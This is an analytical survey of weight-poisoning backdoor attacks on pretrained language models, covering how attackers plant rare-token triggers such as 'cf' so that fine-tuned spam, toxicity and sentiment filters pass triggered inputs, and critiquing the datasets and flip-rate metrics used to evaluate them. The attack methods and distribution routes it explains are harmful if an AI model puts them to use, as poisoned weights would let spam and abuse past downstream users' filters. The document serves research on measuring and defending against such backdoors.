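# Evaluating backdoor persistence in fine-tuned sentiment, toxicity and spam classifiers

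## How a backdoor in pretrained weights reaches a fine-tuned classifier

Weight poisoning is an attack on people who build software from language models trained by someone else. The attacker alters a model's weights, the millions of numbers that determine how it responds to text, and publishes them. After a user downloads the weights and trains them further for their own purpose, the attacker can still steer the resulting model by putting a chosen word into its input. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) demonstrated the attack on classifiers for sentiment, toxic language and spam. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a review, found that most work on language-model backdoors targets text classification.

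### A spam filter on downloaded weights

Suppose a company wants a spam filter but can't afford to train a language model from scratch, so it downloads one. The model's developer has already done the *pretraining*, a long run of training on unlabelled text, typically to predict missing or following words. The company then does the *fine-tuning* by training the model further on several thousand of its own emails, each marked "spam" or "not spam", until the model sorts new mail well.

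Suppose an attacker prepared the pretrained weights so that the fine-tuned spam filter passes any message containing the token "cf". This hidden response is a *backdoor*, the token is its *trigger*, and "not spam", the label the attacker wants triggered messages to receive, is the *target class*. A spammer who knows the trigger can get an advertisement into the inbox by adding "cf" to it. The company doesn't notice the backdoor because it tests the filter only on ordinary mail, which the filter classifies correctly.

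The trigger is normally a rare token. A common word such as "the" would activate the backdoor on unrelated mail, and the company would notice. The company's own examples would also contain the word so often that fine-tuning would probably overwrite the response. Kurita and colleagues mostly used two-letter strings. In one of their film-review examples, inserting a single token raised the model's confidence that a scathing sentence was positive from 0.10% to 100%. Meaningful words can also work. When the researchers used the names of five technology companies as triggers, including Airbnb and Nvidia, the model classified every negative sentence in the test as positive.

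Distributing such weights does not look hard. An attacker could pose as a mirror for a well-known model or advertise weights specialised for some field. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of pretrained models, and found 22 linked entries with no checksum for verifying the download. Another model did not match its published checksum. It had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch.

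### Who controls which step

Two other attacks produce a classifier that behaves the same way, and papers do not always distinguish them from weight poisoning. They differ in what the attacker supplies and in who trains the model last.

| Attack | What the attacker supplies | Who trains last | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning the user's training data | Some of the labelled examples | The user | The dataset, and the classifier's accuracy |
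| Tampering with a finished classifier | The classifier itself | The attacker | The classifier's accuracy |
| Weight poisoning | The starting weights | The user, on clean data | The accuracy after fine-tuning |

Dai and Chen (2019) give a simple example of training-data poisoning in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*. Their attacker can change part of the training data but not the training process or the final model. They inserted a fixed, innocuous sentence into negative film reviews, relabelled those reviews as positive and added them to the training data. With 1% of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time.

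Outsourced training is the standard scenario for a backdoor in a finished classifier. In Gu and colleagues' version, the user sends a network design to an outside trainer, gets weights back, checks their accuracy on held-out data and deploys the model. Nobody trains it again, so the backdoor does not have to survive fine-tuning. Their backdoored street-sign classifier classified more than 90% of stop signs bearing a small sticker as speed-limit signs.

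In weight poisoning, the user trains the model further after the attacker releases the weights, and chooses the data, learning rate and length of training. Kurita and colleagues describe the 2017 work by Gu and colleagues as an attack on final weights, but Gu and colleagues also tested partial retraining. They had a user retrain a backdoored American traffic sign classifier on Swedish signs, replacing only the last, fully connected layers and leaving the earlier layers as the attacker had made them. The resulting model scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, while a model built the same way from clean weights scored 72.7% and 70.2%. Some of the backdoor therefore survived, but the user hadn't retrained the layers that contained the trigger-sensitive neurons. The 2020 experiments by Kurita and colleagues were a harder test because they fine-tuned every weight.

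The word "poisoning" causes some confusion here because a weight-poisoning attacker usually does train on poisoned examples, but on the attacker's own machine and before release, so the user's data stays clean. The attacker may also skip training and edit the weights of an already-trained model directly, with no poisoned data. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) studies this kind of attack. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, which accordingly has separate entries for backdoor poisoning and model poisoning and lists model poisoning among supply-chain attacks.

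"Pretrained" also needs qualifying. In *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) criticise earlier work for mixing up attack scenarios. They reserve "releasing pre-trained models" for an attacker who has only unlabelled text and does not know the user's task. They class the strongest 2020 attack as "releasing fine-tuned models", because its attacker has already trained on labelled examples of the task. That seems more exact. The weights in the 2020 experiments are pretrained in the sense that the attacker offers them as a starting point, but the attacker has already guessed the user's task, such as sentiment classification, and trained them for it.

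Kurita and colleagues write the attacker's aim as

θ_P = arg min L_P(FT(θ))

where θ is a set of weights the attacker might release, θ_P the set the attacker is looking for and FT the user's whole fine-tuning run. L_P is a loss, a number that is small when the model puts triggered inputs in the target class. The attacker wants the weights for which this loss comes out smallest after fine-tuning. There is a side condition, which is that the poisoned weights must fine-tune to about the same quality on the user's task as honest weights would, or the user may suspect something. What makes the problem hard is that FT happens later and elsewhere, so the attacker has to work from a guess at it.

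### The order of the test

In a published evaluation, the same researchers act as both attacker and user. The 2020 evaluation used BERT, a popular pretrained model from Google, and followed these steps.

1. As the attacker, they poison the pretrained weights.
2. As the user, they fine-tune those weights on clean labelled data, with no triggers in it.
3. They measure clean performance, meaning accuracy or macro F1 (an average over the classes) on inputs without the trigger.
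4. They take held-out inputs from outside the target class, such as spam messages or negative reviews, and insert triggers: one in a short review sentence, thirty in a long email.
5. They count how many of these inputs the classifier now assigns to the target class. The resulting share is the label flip rate.
6. They repeat steps 2 to 5 from unpoisoned weights, which gives a clean reference model.

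Step 4 leaves out inputs that already belong to the target class, since a "not spam" message that stays "not spam" can't show whether there is a backdoor. Step 2 makes this a test of weight poisoning, because without it the flip rate would describe a tampered classifier that no user had trained.

The reference model matters because every classifier makes mistakes. On sentiment, the model that Kurita and colleagues fine-tuned from clean weights had a label flip rate of 4.2% and an accuracy of 92.9%. Their strongest attack, in which the attacker had the user's dataset, raised the flip rate to 100% and left accuracy at 92.3%. Without the clean model's results, a reader couldn't tell that the poisoning caused nearly all of the flips and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points.

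### What the attacker knows about the user's data

The attacker in these experiments never knows the user's learning rate or optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights). Kurita and colleagues test two settings that differ in what the attacker knows about the data.

*Full data knowledge* means that the attacker has the whole dataset on which the user will fine-tune. The attacker can read the dataset and test the attack on it but cannot alter the user's copy, so the user still trains on clean data. The assumption holds when the user fine-tunes on a public dataset, and roughly holds when the attacker can scrape similar text from public sources. Kurita and colleagues include it partly because a defence should not depend on secrecy, and partly to see how well the attack could work at best.

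Under *domain shift*, the attacker has only a proxy dataset, a different one for a similar task. To attack a classifier of film-review sentences, for instance, the attacker might poison the weights using restaurant or product reviews. Cheng and colleagues call this a "gray-box" attacker, who knows the model's architecture and the task but not the user's data or fine-tuning method. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) still uses this setting. It studies LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by training a small number of added weights, and assumes that the attacker has partial knowledge of the task and a proxy dataset whose labels have a similar distribution.

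The term "domain shift" can overstate the gap between the attacker's data and the user's. The attacker still knows what the user wants to classify, and the proxy dataset has the same two labels. The attack as first tuned failed on spam, so Kurita and colleagues (2020) retuned one hyperparameter on held-out messages from Enron, the dataset on which their user fine-tunes, and they list that value for their spam experiments generally. The spam result under domain shift therefore probably depends partly on data that such an attacker would not have. *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* (2021) keeps both settings and adds a stricter one, "data-free", in which the attacker has no task data and works from general text such as Wikipedia articles.

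### BadNet, RIPPLe and RIPPLES

Kurita and colleagues compare three ways of producing the poisoned weights.

In the BadNet method, the attacker trains a model on poisoned examples to give the target class whenever the trigger appears, then publishes the model. The method includes no step to make the backdoor survive the user's fine-tuning. The name comes from Gu and colleagues, who used it for the backdoored network itself, so its meaning varies slightly between papers.

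RIPPLe (Restricted Inner Product Poison Learning) adds a penalty to the attacker's training loss to help the backdoor survive fine-tuning. Each step of the user's training moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the user's loss. If that direction conflicts with the one that strengthens the backdoor, the step undoes some of the attacker's work. The penalty applies when the two directions conflict, so it favours weights where fine-tuning will damage the backdoor less. The attacker estimates the user's direction from the real dataset or the proxy, whichever is available.

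Before applying RIPPLe, RIPPLES replaces the trigger words' embeddings, the vectors that represent them in the language model, with one derived from words that already indicate the target class, such as "great" for positive sentiment. Fine-tuning leaves those embeddings almost unchanged because the triggers hardly ever occur in the user's data.

The benefit of the refinements depends on the task. On sentiment, all three methods reached a 100% flip rate when the attacker's proxy was Yelp or Amazon reviews. They differed only when the proxy was IMDb film reviews, where BadNet reached 14.5%, RIPPLe 99.8% and RIPPLES 100%. On offensive language, with comments from the Jigsaw dataset as the proxy, the flip rates were 74.2%, 80.4% and 96.7% respectively. Spam was the hardest task. Even with full data knowledge, RIPPLES flipped only 57.8% of spam messages, so the example of a filter that lets *any*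 message through overstates what the 2020 attack achieved.

Results also vary when the attack method stays the same. Cui and colleagues used RIPPLES to poison a model on IMDb, fine-tuned it on clean data from SST-2, a smaller set of film-review sentences, and measured an attack success rate of 100%. When they swapped the two datasets, poisoning on SST-2 and fine-tuning on IMDb, the rate was 16.81%. The first experiment alone would have suggested that the backdoor was close to permanent. A high score on this test therefore may not generalize to a user who trains differently, a task with more labels or free-text output, or a model that goes through several rounds of training before anyone uses it.

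## The sentiment, offensive-language and spam datasets

Kurita and colleagues used nine public datasets in their 2020 experiments. The user in these experiments fine-tunes a model on SST-2 for sentiment, OffensEval for offensive language or Enron for spam. The other six datasets are proxies for these three in the domain-shift setting. Other researchers had built all nine for ordinary text classification, and how they obtained the labels affects what a backdoor score means.

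| Dataset | Role in 2020 | Texts | Class balance | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | User's data, sentiment | About 67,000 phrases for training, 872 sentences for development, from film reviews | Roughly even | Crowdworkers |
| IMDb | Proxy, sentiment | 50,000 film reviews | Even | Star ratings |
| Yelp | Proxy, sentiment | 598,000 reviews of businesses | Even | Star ratings |
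| Amazon | Proxy, sentiment | 8,000 product reviews | Even | Star ratings |
| OffensEval | User's data, offensive language | 14,100 tweets | One third offensive | Crowdworkers |
| Jigsaw | Proxy, offensive language | About 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages | About 10% toxic | Crowdworkers |
| Twitter | Proxy, offensive language | About 80,000 tweets | Four classes, mostly "normal" | Crowdworkers |
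| Enron | User's data, spam | 33,716 emails | 51% spam | Where the email came from |
| Lingspam | Proxy, spam | 2,893 emails | 16.6% spam | Where the email came from |

### How the labels came about

SST-2 is the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which Socher and colleagues published in 2013. They broke 11,855 film-review sentences into phrases and had three people rate each phrase on a scale from very negative to very positive. SST-2 leaves out the neutral ones. Kurita and colleagues measured flip rates on the development set, which has 428 negative sentences, so each sentence changes the flip rate by about 0.2 percentage points.

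The labels in the IMDb, Yelp and Amazon datasets come from the reviewers' own star ratings, not from separate raters. In IMDb, which Maas and colleagues released in 2011, reviews rated seven or more out of ten count as positive and those rated four or less count as negative. The dataset leaves out reviews with ratings in between.

Deciding whether a tweet is offensive is harder. Zampieri and colleagues (2019), who built the OffensEval data, asked two crowdworkers about each tweet, added a third when the two disagreed, and used the majority label. The first two agreed only about 60% of the time, so many labels reflect a two-to-one vote. When a poisoned classifier passes a tweet labeled "offensive", the tweet counts toward the flip rate even if one of the three annotators judged it inoffensive.

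The two proxies for OffensEval use different labeling criteria. Jigsaw's annotators judged whether comments from discussions between Wikipedia editors were toxic. Founta and colleagues (2018) sorted tweets into normal, spam, abusive and hateful, so anyone who wants two labels has to decide how to treat the spam. Moving from either dataset to OffensEval changes both the definition of the task and the kind of text.

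For the spam sets, the label mostly records which pile a message came from, which causes the most trouble of all.

### Which class the attacker wants

Kurita and colleagues (2020) chose positive, non-toxic and not spam as the attacker's target classes. For offensive language and spam, the attacker wants to get a message past a filter. Sentiment classifiers don't block anything, so either class could serve as the target. Li, Song and colleagues also targeted "not spam" in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021), but for sentiment they chose negative. Their SST-2 flip rates count positive sentences that turn negative, while Kurita and colleagues count negative sentences that turn positive. The dataset and the metric have the same names in both papers, but the numbers come from different sentences and aren't directly comparable.

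### A trigger every eleven words

Kurita and colleagues chose their triggers from five nonsense strings: "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb". They inserted one into each SST-2 sentence, three into each OffensEval tweet and thirty into each Enron email, and reported average lengths of about 11, 32 and 328 words, respectively. The ratio of triggers to words is therefore nearly constant across the datasets, at 9.1%, 9.4% and 9.1%, or about one trigger for every eleven words of original text.

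At this density, a short sentence contains a single trigger, an odd token that a reader might take for a typo. Triggers are much harder to miss in an email. A 150-word advertisement would need about 14, and an average Enron email would need thirty, with each of the five strings appearing about six times. Such a message might pass the filter but still fail to fool the recipient. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (Tang and Li, 2025) makes this point about a related attack, in which a spammer adds words that a filter associates with legitimate mail. The recipient still reads whatever gets through, and a jumble of unrelated words is likely to look suspicious.

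Kurita and colleagues respond that an item in the Enron data is a chain of several emails, so each individual email would carry far fewer triggers. Chains are common in Enron mail, and *Memorization of Named Entities in Fine-tuned BERT Models* (2022) describes many of them in the raw message bodies. But the argument doesn't help much, because spreading thirty triggers over a chain leaves their density unchanged. The flip rate also depends only on the spam messages, most of which came from junk-mail collections, where reply chains are presumably rare.

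The SST-2 figure, by contrast, needs to be corrected downward. An average of 11 words fits the short phrases in the training data, but the test uses whole sentences, which average about 19 words, so the density at test time is probably nearer 5%. One of the attacked sentences that Kurita and colleagues print has one trigger in 42 words, or about 2%, and the model's confidence that it was positive still rose from 0.11% to 100%. For short texts, the attack can therefore succeed at densities well below 9%.

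Longer texts seem to need more triggers. Li and colleagues normally inserted one trigger per text, whatever its length, and suspected that this was why their attacks did worse on IMDb, where reviews average 230 words, than on SST-2. In a separate experiment, they varied the number of triggers. Their own method, which trains the backdoor into the early layers that fine-tuning changes least, flipped 15.0% of IMDb reviews with one trigger per review, 40.4% with five and 55.7% with ten. RIPPLe's rate rose only from 11.5% to 17.5%. Li and colleagues describe the highest setting as a trigger every ten words, but ten triggers in an average review would be one every 23 words. Either the description is approximate or the model processed only part of each review.

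The user chooses how much of a text the model reads, and this choice could matter a lot for email. Tang and Li cut every message to 32 tokens before giving it to BERT. If an attacker scattered thirty triggers evenly through an average Enron email, only two or three would fall within those 32 tokens. The attacker could move all the triggers to the beginning, where the classifier is sure to read them, but the recipient would be sure to see them too. Kurita and colleagues found that the trigger's position made almost no difference, but they tested this on SST-2, where the sentences are short.

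A smaller problem is that the strings may not be rare in email. Kurita and colleagues picked them because each appears fewer than 5,000 times in a large corpus of books, but in email "mb" can mean megabytes and "mn" can mean Minnesota.

### What the reviews and comments measure

RIPPLES needs words that indicate the target class. Kurita and colleagues publish lists of these words, which are also useful for checking the datasets. They trained a simple bag-of-words classifier on each dataset and selected the words with the most weight towards the target class, favouring common words. The lists show which words in the data could help a classifier predict that class, but the poisoned BERT model may have relied on other features.

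The word lists for the sentiment datasets look reasonable. IMDb's includes "great", "excellent" and "wonderful", and Yelp's includes "delicious" and "amazing". But the IMDb list also includes the number 7. Reviewers often write their score in the text, and 7 is the lowest score labelled positive in the dataset, so some reviews contain their own label. This leak is minor, and the dataset otherwise seems to measure sentiment.

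The lists for offensive language are more mixed. Words such as "thank", "best" and "beautiful" do suggest inoffensive text. But the OffensEval list also has "conservatives" and the word fragment "##fa", probably the end of "antifa". Neither is polite or impolite. "Conservatives" and "antifa" were among the search terms that Zampieri and colleagues used to find tweets, so the weight of these entries probably reflects how the tweets were collected. A classifier could therefore learn to treat certain political topics as a sign that a tweet is harmless. The ten Jigsaw entries include "barns", from the "barnstars" that Wikipedia editors award each other, so a classifier trained on Jigsaw can recognise friendly comments by a custom that hardly exists outside Wikipedia.

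An attacker who uses Jigsaw as a proxy would build the trigger's embedding by averaging the embeddings of ten words, one of which is "barns". A few strange words in the average may do no harm, and the attack did transfer to OffensEval fairly well. On spam, the same procedure averages much less suitable words.

### Whose mailbox is it?

Metsis, Androutsopoulos and Paliouras (2006) built the Enron spam set in *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes* by combining legitimate messages from particular Enron employees with fresh spam. According to *Adaptive Spam Detection Inspired by a Cross-Regulation Model of Immune Dynamics* (2008), the legitimate mail comes from six personal mailboxes made public after the Enron scandal, and the spam comes from outside sources, including the SpamAssassin corpus and the collections of Bruce Guenter and Paliouras.

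This design suited Metsis and colleagues' aim of simulating personal spam filters, since a personal filter should learn what its owner's normal mail looks like. They also kept the messages in order of arrival and varied the proportion of spam over time, which made their data more realistic than earlier benchmarks. However, the pooled mailboxes make a poor general test of spam detection, because a classifier can do well by recognising text specific to Enron.

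The word list suggests that a classifier can easily recognise legitimate Enron mail from clues specific to the dataset. For this class, Kurita and colleagues list "en", "##ron", "vince", "thanks", "louise", "2001" and "attached". The first two are the pieces into which BERT splits the company's name. "Vince" and "louise" are probably Vince Kaminski and Louise Kitchen, who owned two of the six mailboxes. The year is also a clue, since Enron collapsed at the end of 2001 and Metsis and colleagues added spam that was recent in 2006. Only "thanks" and "attached" would help a filter at another company.

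BERT may not have used these clues, since spam from that period is easy to recognise without them. Kurita and colleagues point to repeated mentions of drugs and get-rich-quick schemes, and they suspect that such strong signals made it hard for a trigger to override the spam label. That is plausible, but the mailbox clues could also explain why triggers struggled. If the classifier has learned that legitimate mail mentions Enron or its staff, then a message without those words already looks like spam, and a trigger has to make up for their absence. One could test this by adding "vince" and "louise" to spam and measuring how often an unpoisoned filter lets it through.

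Tang and Li attacked fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 spam filters by adding "magic words" to spam. These words appear only in a dataset's legitimate mail, and Tang and Li used an older kind of classifier to pick the most influential ones. They also trained filters on one dataset and tested them on another, for instance training on Lingspam and testing on Enron, to see how much the filters depended on quirks of a particular dataset. They conclude that the models work as spam filters but are vulnerable both to magic words and to a change of dataset. Neither experiment involves a backdoor, so the data alone may partly explain how easily an attacker can get spam past an Enron-trained filter.

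Lingspam shows the same flaw even more clearly. In *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues (2000) combined 2,412 messages from a moderated mailing list for linguists with 481 spam messages that Androutsopoulos had received. They acknowledged that the linguists' messages were more specialised than most people's mail, although the list also carried job postings, software announcements and occasional angry replies. They intended the corpus for preliminary conclusions "until better public corpora become available". Twenty years later, Kurita and colleagues used it to represent the user's data.

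The words that indicate legitimate mail in Lingspam include "language", "linguistics", "of", "the" and several punctuation marks. In the domain-shift test, RIPPLES averages the embeddings of these tokens to make the trigger's embedding. The trigger may be only a weak sign of legitimate mail for a classifier that later learns to recognise mail from an energy company. The proxy and the user's data are both for spam detection, but the easiest way to tell the classes apart is different in each.

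The age of the spam datasets adds to the uncertainty. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016), a review, dates Lingspam to 2000 and the Enron spam set to 2006, and notes that very few public datasets track how spam changes over time. Modern phishing often imitates ordinary business mail. If the trigger was less effective on crude spam because those messages were so obviously spam, a backdoor might work better on today's messages than it did in 2020. It might also work worse, for reasons that nobody has measured on these datasets.

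### The penalty that Enron mail helped to set

Kurita and colleagues set λ, the strength of RIPPLe's penalty, to 0.1 after tuning it on a poisoned version of IMDb. They kept that value for offensive language, which is a fair test of whether the attack works without adjustment. On spam, the model didn't learn the backdoor with λ at 0.1, so they retuned it on Enron messages and lowered it to 0.00001.

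The retuning is legitimate with full data knowledge, since the attacker has the dataset anyway, and it doesn't affect BadNet's results, because BadNet has no penalty. The problem is limited to the RIPPLe and RIPPLES scores with Lingspam as the proxy. The original value produced no backdoor there, so without the adjustment there would have been no attack to measure. This matters even though a single number reveals very little about Enron and a real attacker might have found a workable value by trying several. Tuning on Lingspam or another public spam collection would have avoided the problem.

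The new penalty is also oddly small, at one ten-thousandth of the old one, and may do very little at that strength. It could have more effect than its size suggests if the gradients are much larger on spam than on film reviews. Still, the spam results are weak evidence that the penalty itself helps a backdoor survive fine-tuning.

### Reuse since 2020

The benchmark table in Cheng and colleagues' review includes all nine datasets and lists attack and defence papers by task. Sentiment has by far the longest list. Toxic-language detection has 28 attack papers and 14 defence papers, while spam has 11 attack papers and one defence paper. Researchers have therefore hardly tested defences on spam, the task where the 2020 attack had the most difficulty. Because the table counts papers per task, it doesn't show how many used a specific dataset such as SST-2 or Enron. It also lists OffensEval and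 OLID as separate datasets, although OLID is the set of tweets that Zampieri and colleagues collected for the 2019 OffensEval competition.

Li and colleagues reused four of the nine datasets in two pairs, SST-2 with IMDb and Enron with Lingspam, and used each dataset as a proxy for the other in its pair. This improves on a single fixed proxy because it shows whether a result depends on which dataset the attacker has. It can't remove the shortcuts, which are present whichever dataset is the proxy.

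The spam sets remain in use outside backdoor research. Tang and Li fine-tuned on both in 2025, and *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) uses the Enron spam set to calibrate part of a system for spotting malicious employees. Descriptions of the Enron set have become a little unreliable. The 2026 paper describes 33,716 messages "curated from the original Enron corpus", but the spam came from outside that corpus. Tang and Li give a total of 33,092. The 2016 review lists 16,545 legitimate messages, which fits the larger total, but only 13,496 spam messages, when that total would require about 17,000. Flip rates reported on "Enron" may therefore be based on different sets of messages.

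The 2026 paper takes a precaution that would suit backdoor tests. It uses 2,000 synthetic emails for its simulated company, 300 suspicious and 1,700 harmless. Of the harmless emails, 300 are deliberate near misses, such as approved requests for remote access or emergency maintenance, which use the same security-related vocabulary as the suspicious ones. A classifier that relies on a few telltale words will get these wrong. A spam test could likewise include legitimate mail that mentions money and drugs, and spam addressed to Vince.

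## Label flip rate and its baseline

The label flip rate (LFR) covers only test inputs whose true label is outside the target class:

LFR = (triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class) / (all triggered inputs)

Kurita and colleagues give this formula for an attacker who wants "negative", but their own sentiment attack aimed for "positive", so their denominator on SST-2 is the 428 negative sentences in the development set. That set also has 444 positive sentences, according to Potts's Stanford course handout *Supervised sentiment analysis*. These counts agree with a result in *Reducing Retraining by Recycling Parameter-Efficient Prompts* (2022), where a model that always answers "negative" scores 49.08% on the 872 sentences.

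The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of sentences when the denominator is 428. The clean reference model classified 18 triggered negative sentences as positive (4.2%). BadNet with IMDb as the proxy flipped 62 (14.5%), and RIPPLe with the same proxy flipped 427 (99.8%).

LFR leaves out the 444 positive sentences, so a broken classifier that answered "positive" to everything would get a perfect score. Kurita and colleagues seem to have produced one. When they raised the attacker's learning rate with IMDb as the proxy, training diverged, and the resulting model had an LFR of 100% and an accuracy of 50.9%, exactly the accuracy that always answering "positive" gives on this set. An LFR therefore means little without a clean-performance figure.

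### What a clean model scores

Kurita and colleagues define the LFR in words as the share of inputs that land in the target class "due to the attack", but their formula can't establish the cause. It also counts sentences the classifier would have got wrong anyway, because the evaluator doesn't check that the model classified them correctly before adding the trigger.

With two labels, every misclassified negative sentence is labeled positive, so a clean model's LFR is its error rate on negative sentences that contain a trigger. If a trigger such as "cf" doesn't affect a clean model's predictions, this should be close to the model's ordinary error rate on negative sentences. Kurita and colleagues don't report that ordinary rate, but their SST-2 numbers are consistent with this. An accuracy of 92.9% means about 62 errors in 872 sentences. If 18 of those were on negative sentences and 44 on positive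 ones, the error rates would be 4.2% and 9.9%.

On OffensEval, the clean model's LFR was 7.3%, but it is less certain that this matches its ordinary error rate. *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (2019), the competition's official paper, lists 240 offensive and 620 inoffensive tweets in the test partition. Kurita and colleagues say only that they used a "dev set". It was probably this partition, because five of their six poisoned results below 100% correspond to whole numbers of tweets out of 240, and the sixth is off by a rounding error. A classifier that missed only 7.3% of the offensive tweets would have to mislabel more than a fifth of the inoffensive ones to get the clean model's macro F1 of 80.2. The clean model may have favoured "offensive" that strongly, or the three nonsense strings in each tweet may have made it look more offensive to the model, in which case 7.3% understates the ordinary error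 rate. Running the same tweets without triggers would settle the question.

An attack that had no effect would still have had an LFR of about 4% on SST-2 and 7% on OffensEval, so the baseline should be a clean model's LFR rather than zero. That baseline depends on the model and on how the user trains it. A clean XLNet, another pretrained model, had an LFR of 6.5% on SST-2. A clean BERT fine-tuned with a higher learning rate and smaller batches had an LFR of 6.3% on SST-2 and 13.9% on OffensEval. The clean model used as the baseline therefore has to go through the same fine-tuning as the poisoned one.

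### Results at the default settings

By default, the user in these experiments fine-tunes for three passes over the data with a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 32. Kurita and colleagues obtained these flip rates, in percent:

| User's data | Attacker's data | Clean model | BadNet | RIPPLe | RIPPLES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 (full data knowledge) | 4.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
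| SST-2 | IMDb | 4.2 | 14.5 | 99.8 | 100 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 4.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SST-2 | Amazon | 4.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| OffensEval | OffensEval (full data knowledge) | 7.3 | 99.2 | 100 | 100 |
| OffensEval | Jigsaw | 7.3 | 74.2 | 80.4 | 96.7 |
| OffensEval | Twitter | 7.3 | 79.5 | 87.1 | 100 |

Ten of the twelve poisoned SST-2 results are 100%. SST-2 is too easy at these settings to rank the methods, since even BadNet usually gets a perfect score. OffensEval separates them better. All three methods score near 100% with full data knowledge, but in both proxy-dataset results RIPPLES scores highest, followed by RIPPLe and then BadNet, and only RIPPLES stays above 90%.

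BadNet scored 14.5% with IMDb as the proxy but 100% with Yelp and Amazon. This is odd because IMDb consists of film reviews, like SST-2, and would be expected to be a better proxy than restaurant or product reviews. Kurita and colleagues don't explain the difference. When their appendix repeats the experiment with XLNet, BadNet reaches 94.9% with IMDb and falls to 50.5% with Yelp. Since changing the model changed which proxy gave a low score, the results suggest that BadNet is erratic under domain shift and that IMDb itself isn't the cause. RIPPLe and RIPPLES stayed at 97% or above on XLNet with every proxy.

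It isn't clear that the BadNet model poisoned on IMDb had a working backdoor. Its LFR of 14.5% was about ten points above the clean model's 4.2%, which could indicate a weak backdoor. But its accuracy was only 83.1%, meaning it misclassified 16.9% of ordinary sentences with no trigger present, so an LFR of 14.5% is about what one would expect from its ordinary errors alone. Telling these explanations apart would require the poisoned model's error rate on the same 428 sentences without triggers. This second baseline is useful whenever poisoning has damaged the classifier, because the clean reference model doesn't share that damage.

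None of this undermines the flip rates near 100%. RIPPLES had a flip rate of 100% and an accuracy of 92.3% with full data knowledge, so ordinary mistakes can account for only a few percent of its flips.

### The difference from a clean model

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* that researchers credit backdoors with errors the backdoors didn't cause. They reason that a backdoor attack differs from other ways of fooling a classifier because an attacker has trained the model to respond to a trigger. If a clean model makes the same mistake on the same input, the backdoor can't be the cause. The attack success rate (ASR), which here is the same as the LFR, still counts that mistake as a success.

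They tested this mainly on two "stealthy" attacks, whose triggers are harder to spot than a nonsense word. The style attack rewrites a sentence in the manner of the Bible, Shakespeare, poetry or song lyrics. The syntactic attack paraphrases it to fit a rare grammatical template. For each attack, Shen and colleagues trained one model on clean data and another on partly poisoned data, then ran both on the same triggered test set. They propose reporting the gap between the two, which they call the attack success rate difference:

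ASRD = |ASR(f_p, T_p) − ASR(f_c, T_p)|

Here f_p is the poisoned model, f_c is the clean model and T_p is the set of triggered test inputs. The table below shows some of their results for BERT, in percent. OLID is the OffensEval data, and HateSpeech is a set of forum posts. The last column, calculated from their rates, gives the rise as a share of the inputs that the clean model hadn't already put in the target class.

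| Trigger | Dataset | Clean model | Poisoned model | Difference | Share of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | SST-2 | 8.9 | 100 | 91.1 | 100 |
| Rare word | OLID | 8.2 | 100 | 91.8 | 100 |
| Syntactic | SST-2 | 25.5 | 98.2 | 72.7 | 98 |
| Syntactic | OLID | 3.8 | 99.2 | 95.4 | 99 |
| Bible style | SST-2 | 80.0 | 94.7 | 14.7 | 74 |
| Lyrics style | SST-2 | 85.3 | 91.5 | 6.2 | 42 |
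| Lyrics style | HateSpeech | 90.8 | 90.9 | 0.2 | 2 |

Across four styles and three pretrained models, clean classifiers put about 79% to 85% of the restyled SST-2 sentences in the target class, while poisoned classifiers put 90% to 98% there. Most of the reported success therefore did not come from poisoning. On HateSpeech the gap was so small that Shen and colleagues left the dataset out of their defence experiments, because they didn't count the style attack as a backdoor there.

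Shen and colleagues looked at SST-2 sentences rewritten as poetry and found two reasons for the high flip rates of clean models. A perplexity test, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, classed 21.1% of the sentences as unlike the training data, and a clean model can easily misclassify such text. In other cases the rewriting had changed the sentiment, so the prediction counted as an error was correct. For example, one rewritten sentence reads "this is the great work of polanski", which a classifier would be right to label positive. They give examples of such changes but don't estimate how common they are.

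Their remedy is sound, but their summary of the evidence is too broad. They say that most misclassifications under the stealthy attacks don't come from the trigger, which is true of style triggers but not of syntactic ones. They call an attack significantly overestimated when the clean rate is more than a quarter of the poisoned rate. For BERT, the syntactic attack exceeds that threshold only on SST-2, where the ratio is 0.26. An LSTM, an older kind of network, has a higher ratio on SST-2, with rates of 47.6% clean and 93.1% poisoned. On OLID and on AG's News, a set of news stories in four topics, clean BERT and LSTM models put about 6% or fewer of the paraphrased texts in the target class.

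The style baseline also conflicts with later results. In *BITE*, Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022) tested the same two attacks with a much weaker attacker, who could poison only 1% of the training data and couldn't change labels. Their poisoned BERT put just 17.0% of Bible-style SST-2 sentences in the target class. A clean model is unlikely to put more of them there than a poisoned one, so the clean rate was presumably 17% or less, far below the 80% that Shen and colleagues measured. The two teams may have generated or selected the rewritten sentences differently. The syntactic results are easier to reconcile. Gupta and colleagues report 30.9%, only about five points above the clean rate of 25.5% in the earlier experiment. If that baseline applies here too, the backdoor didn't cause most of the 30.9% either, which the attack success rate alone doesn't show.

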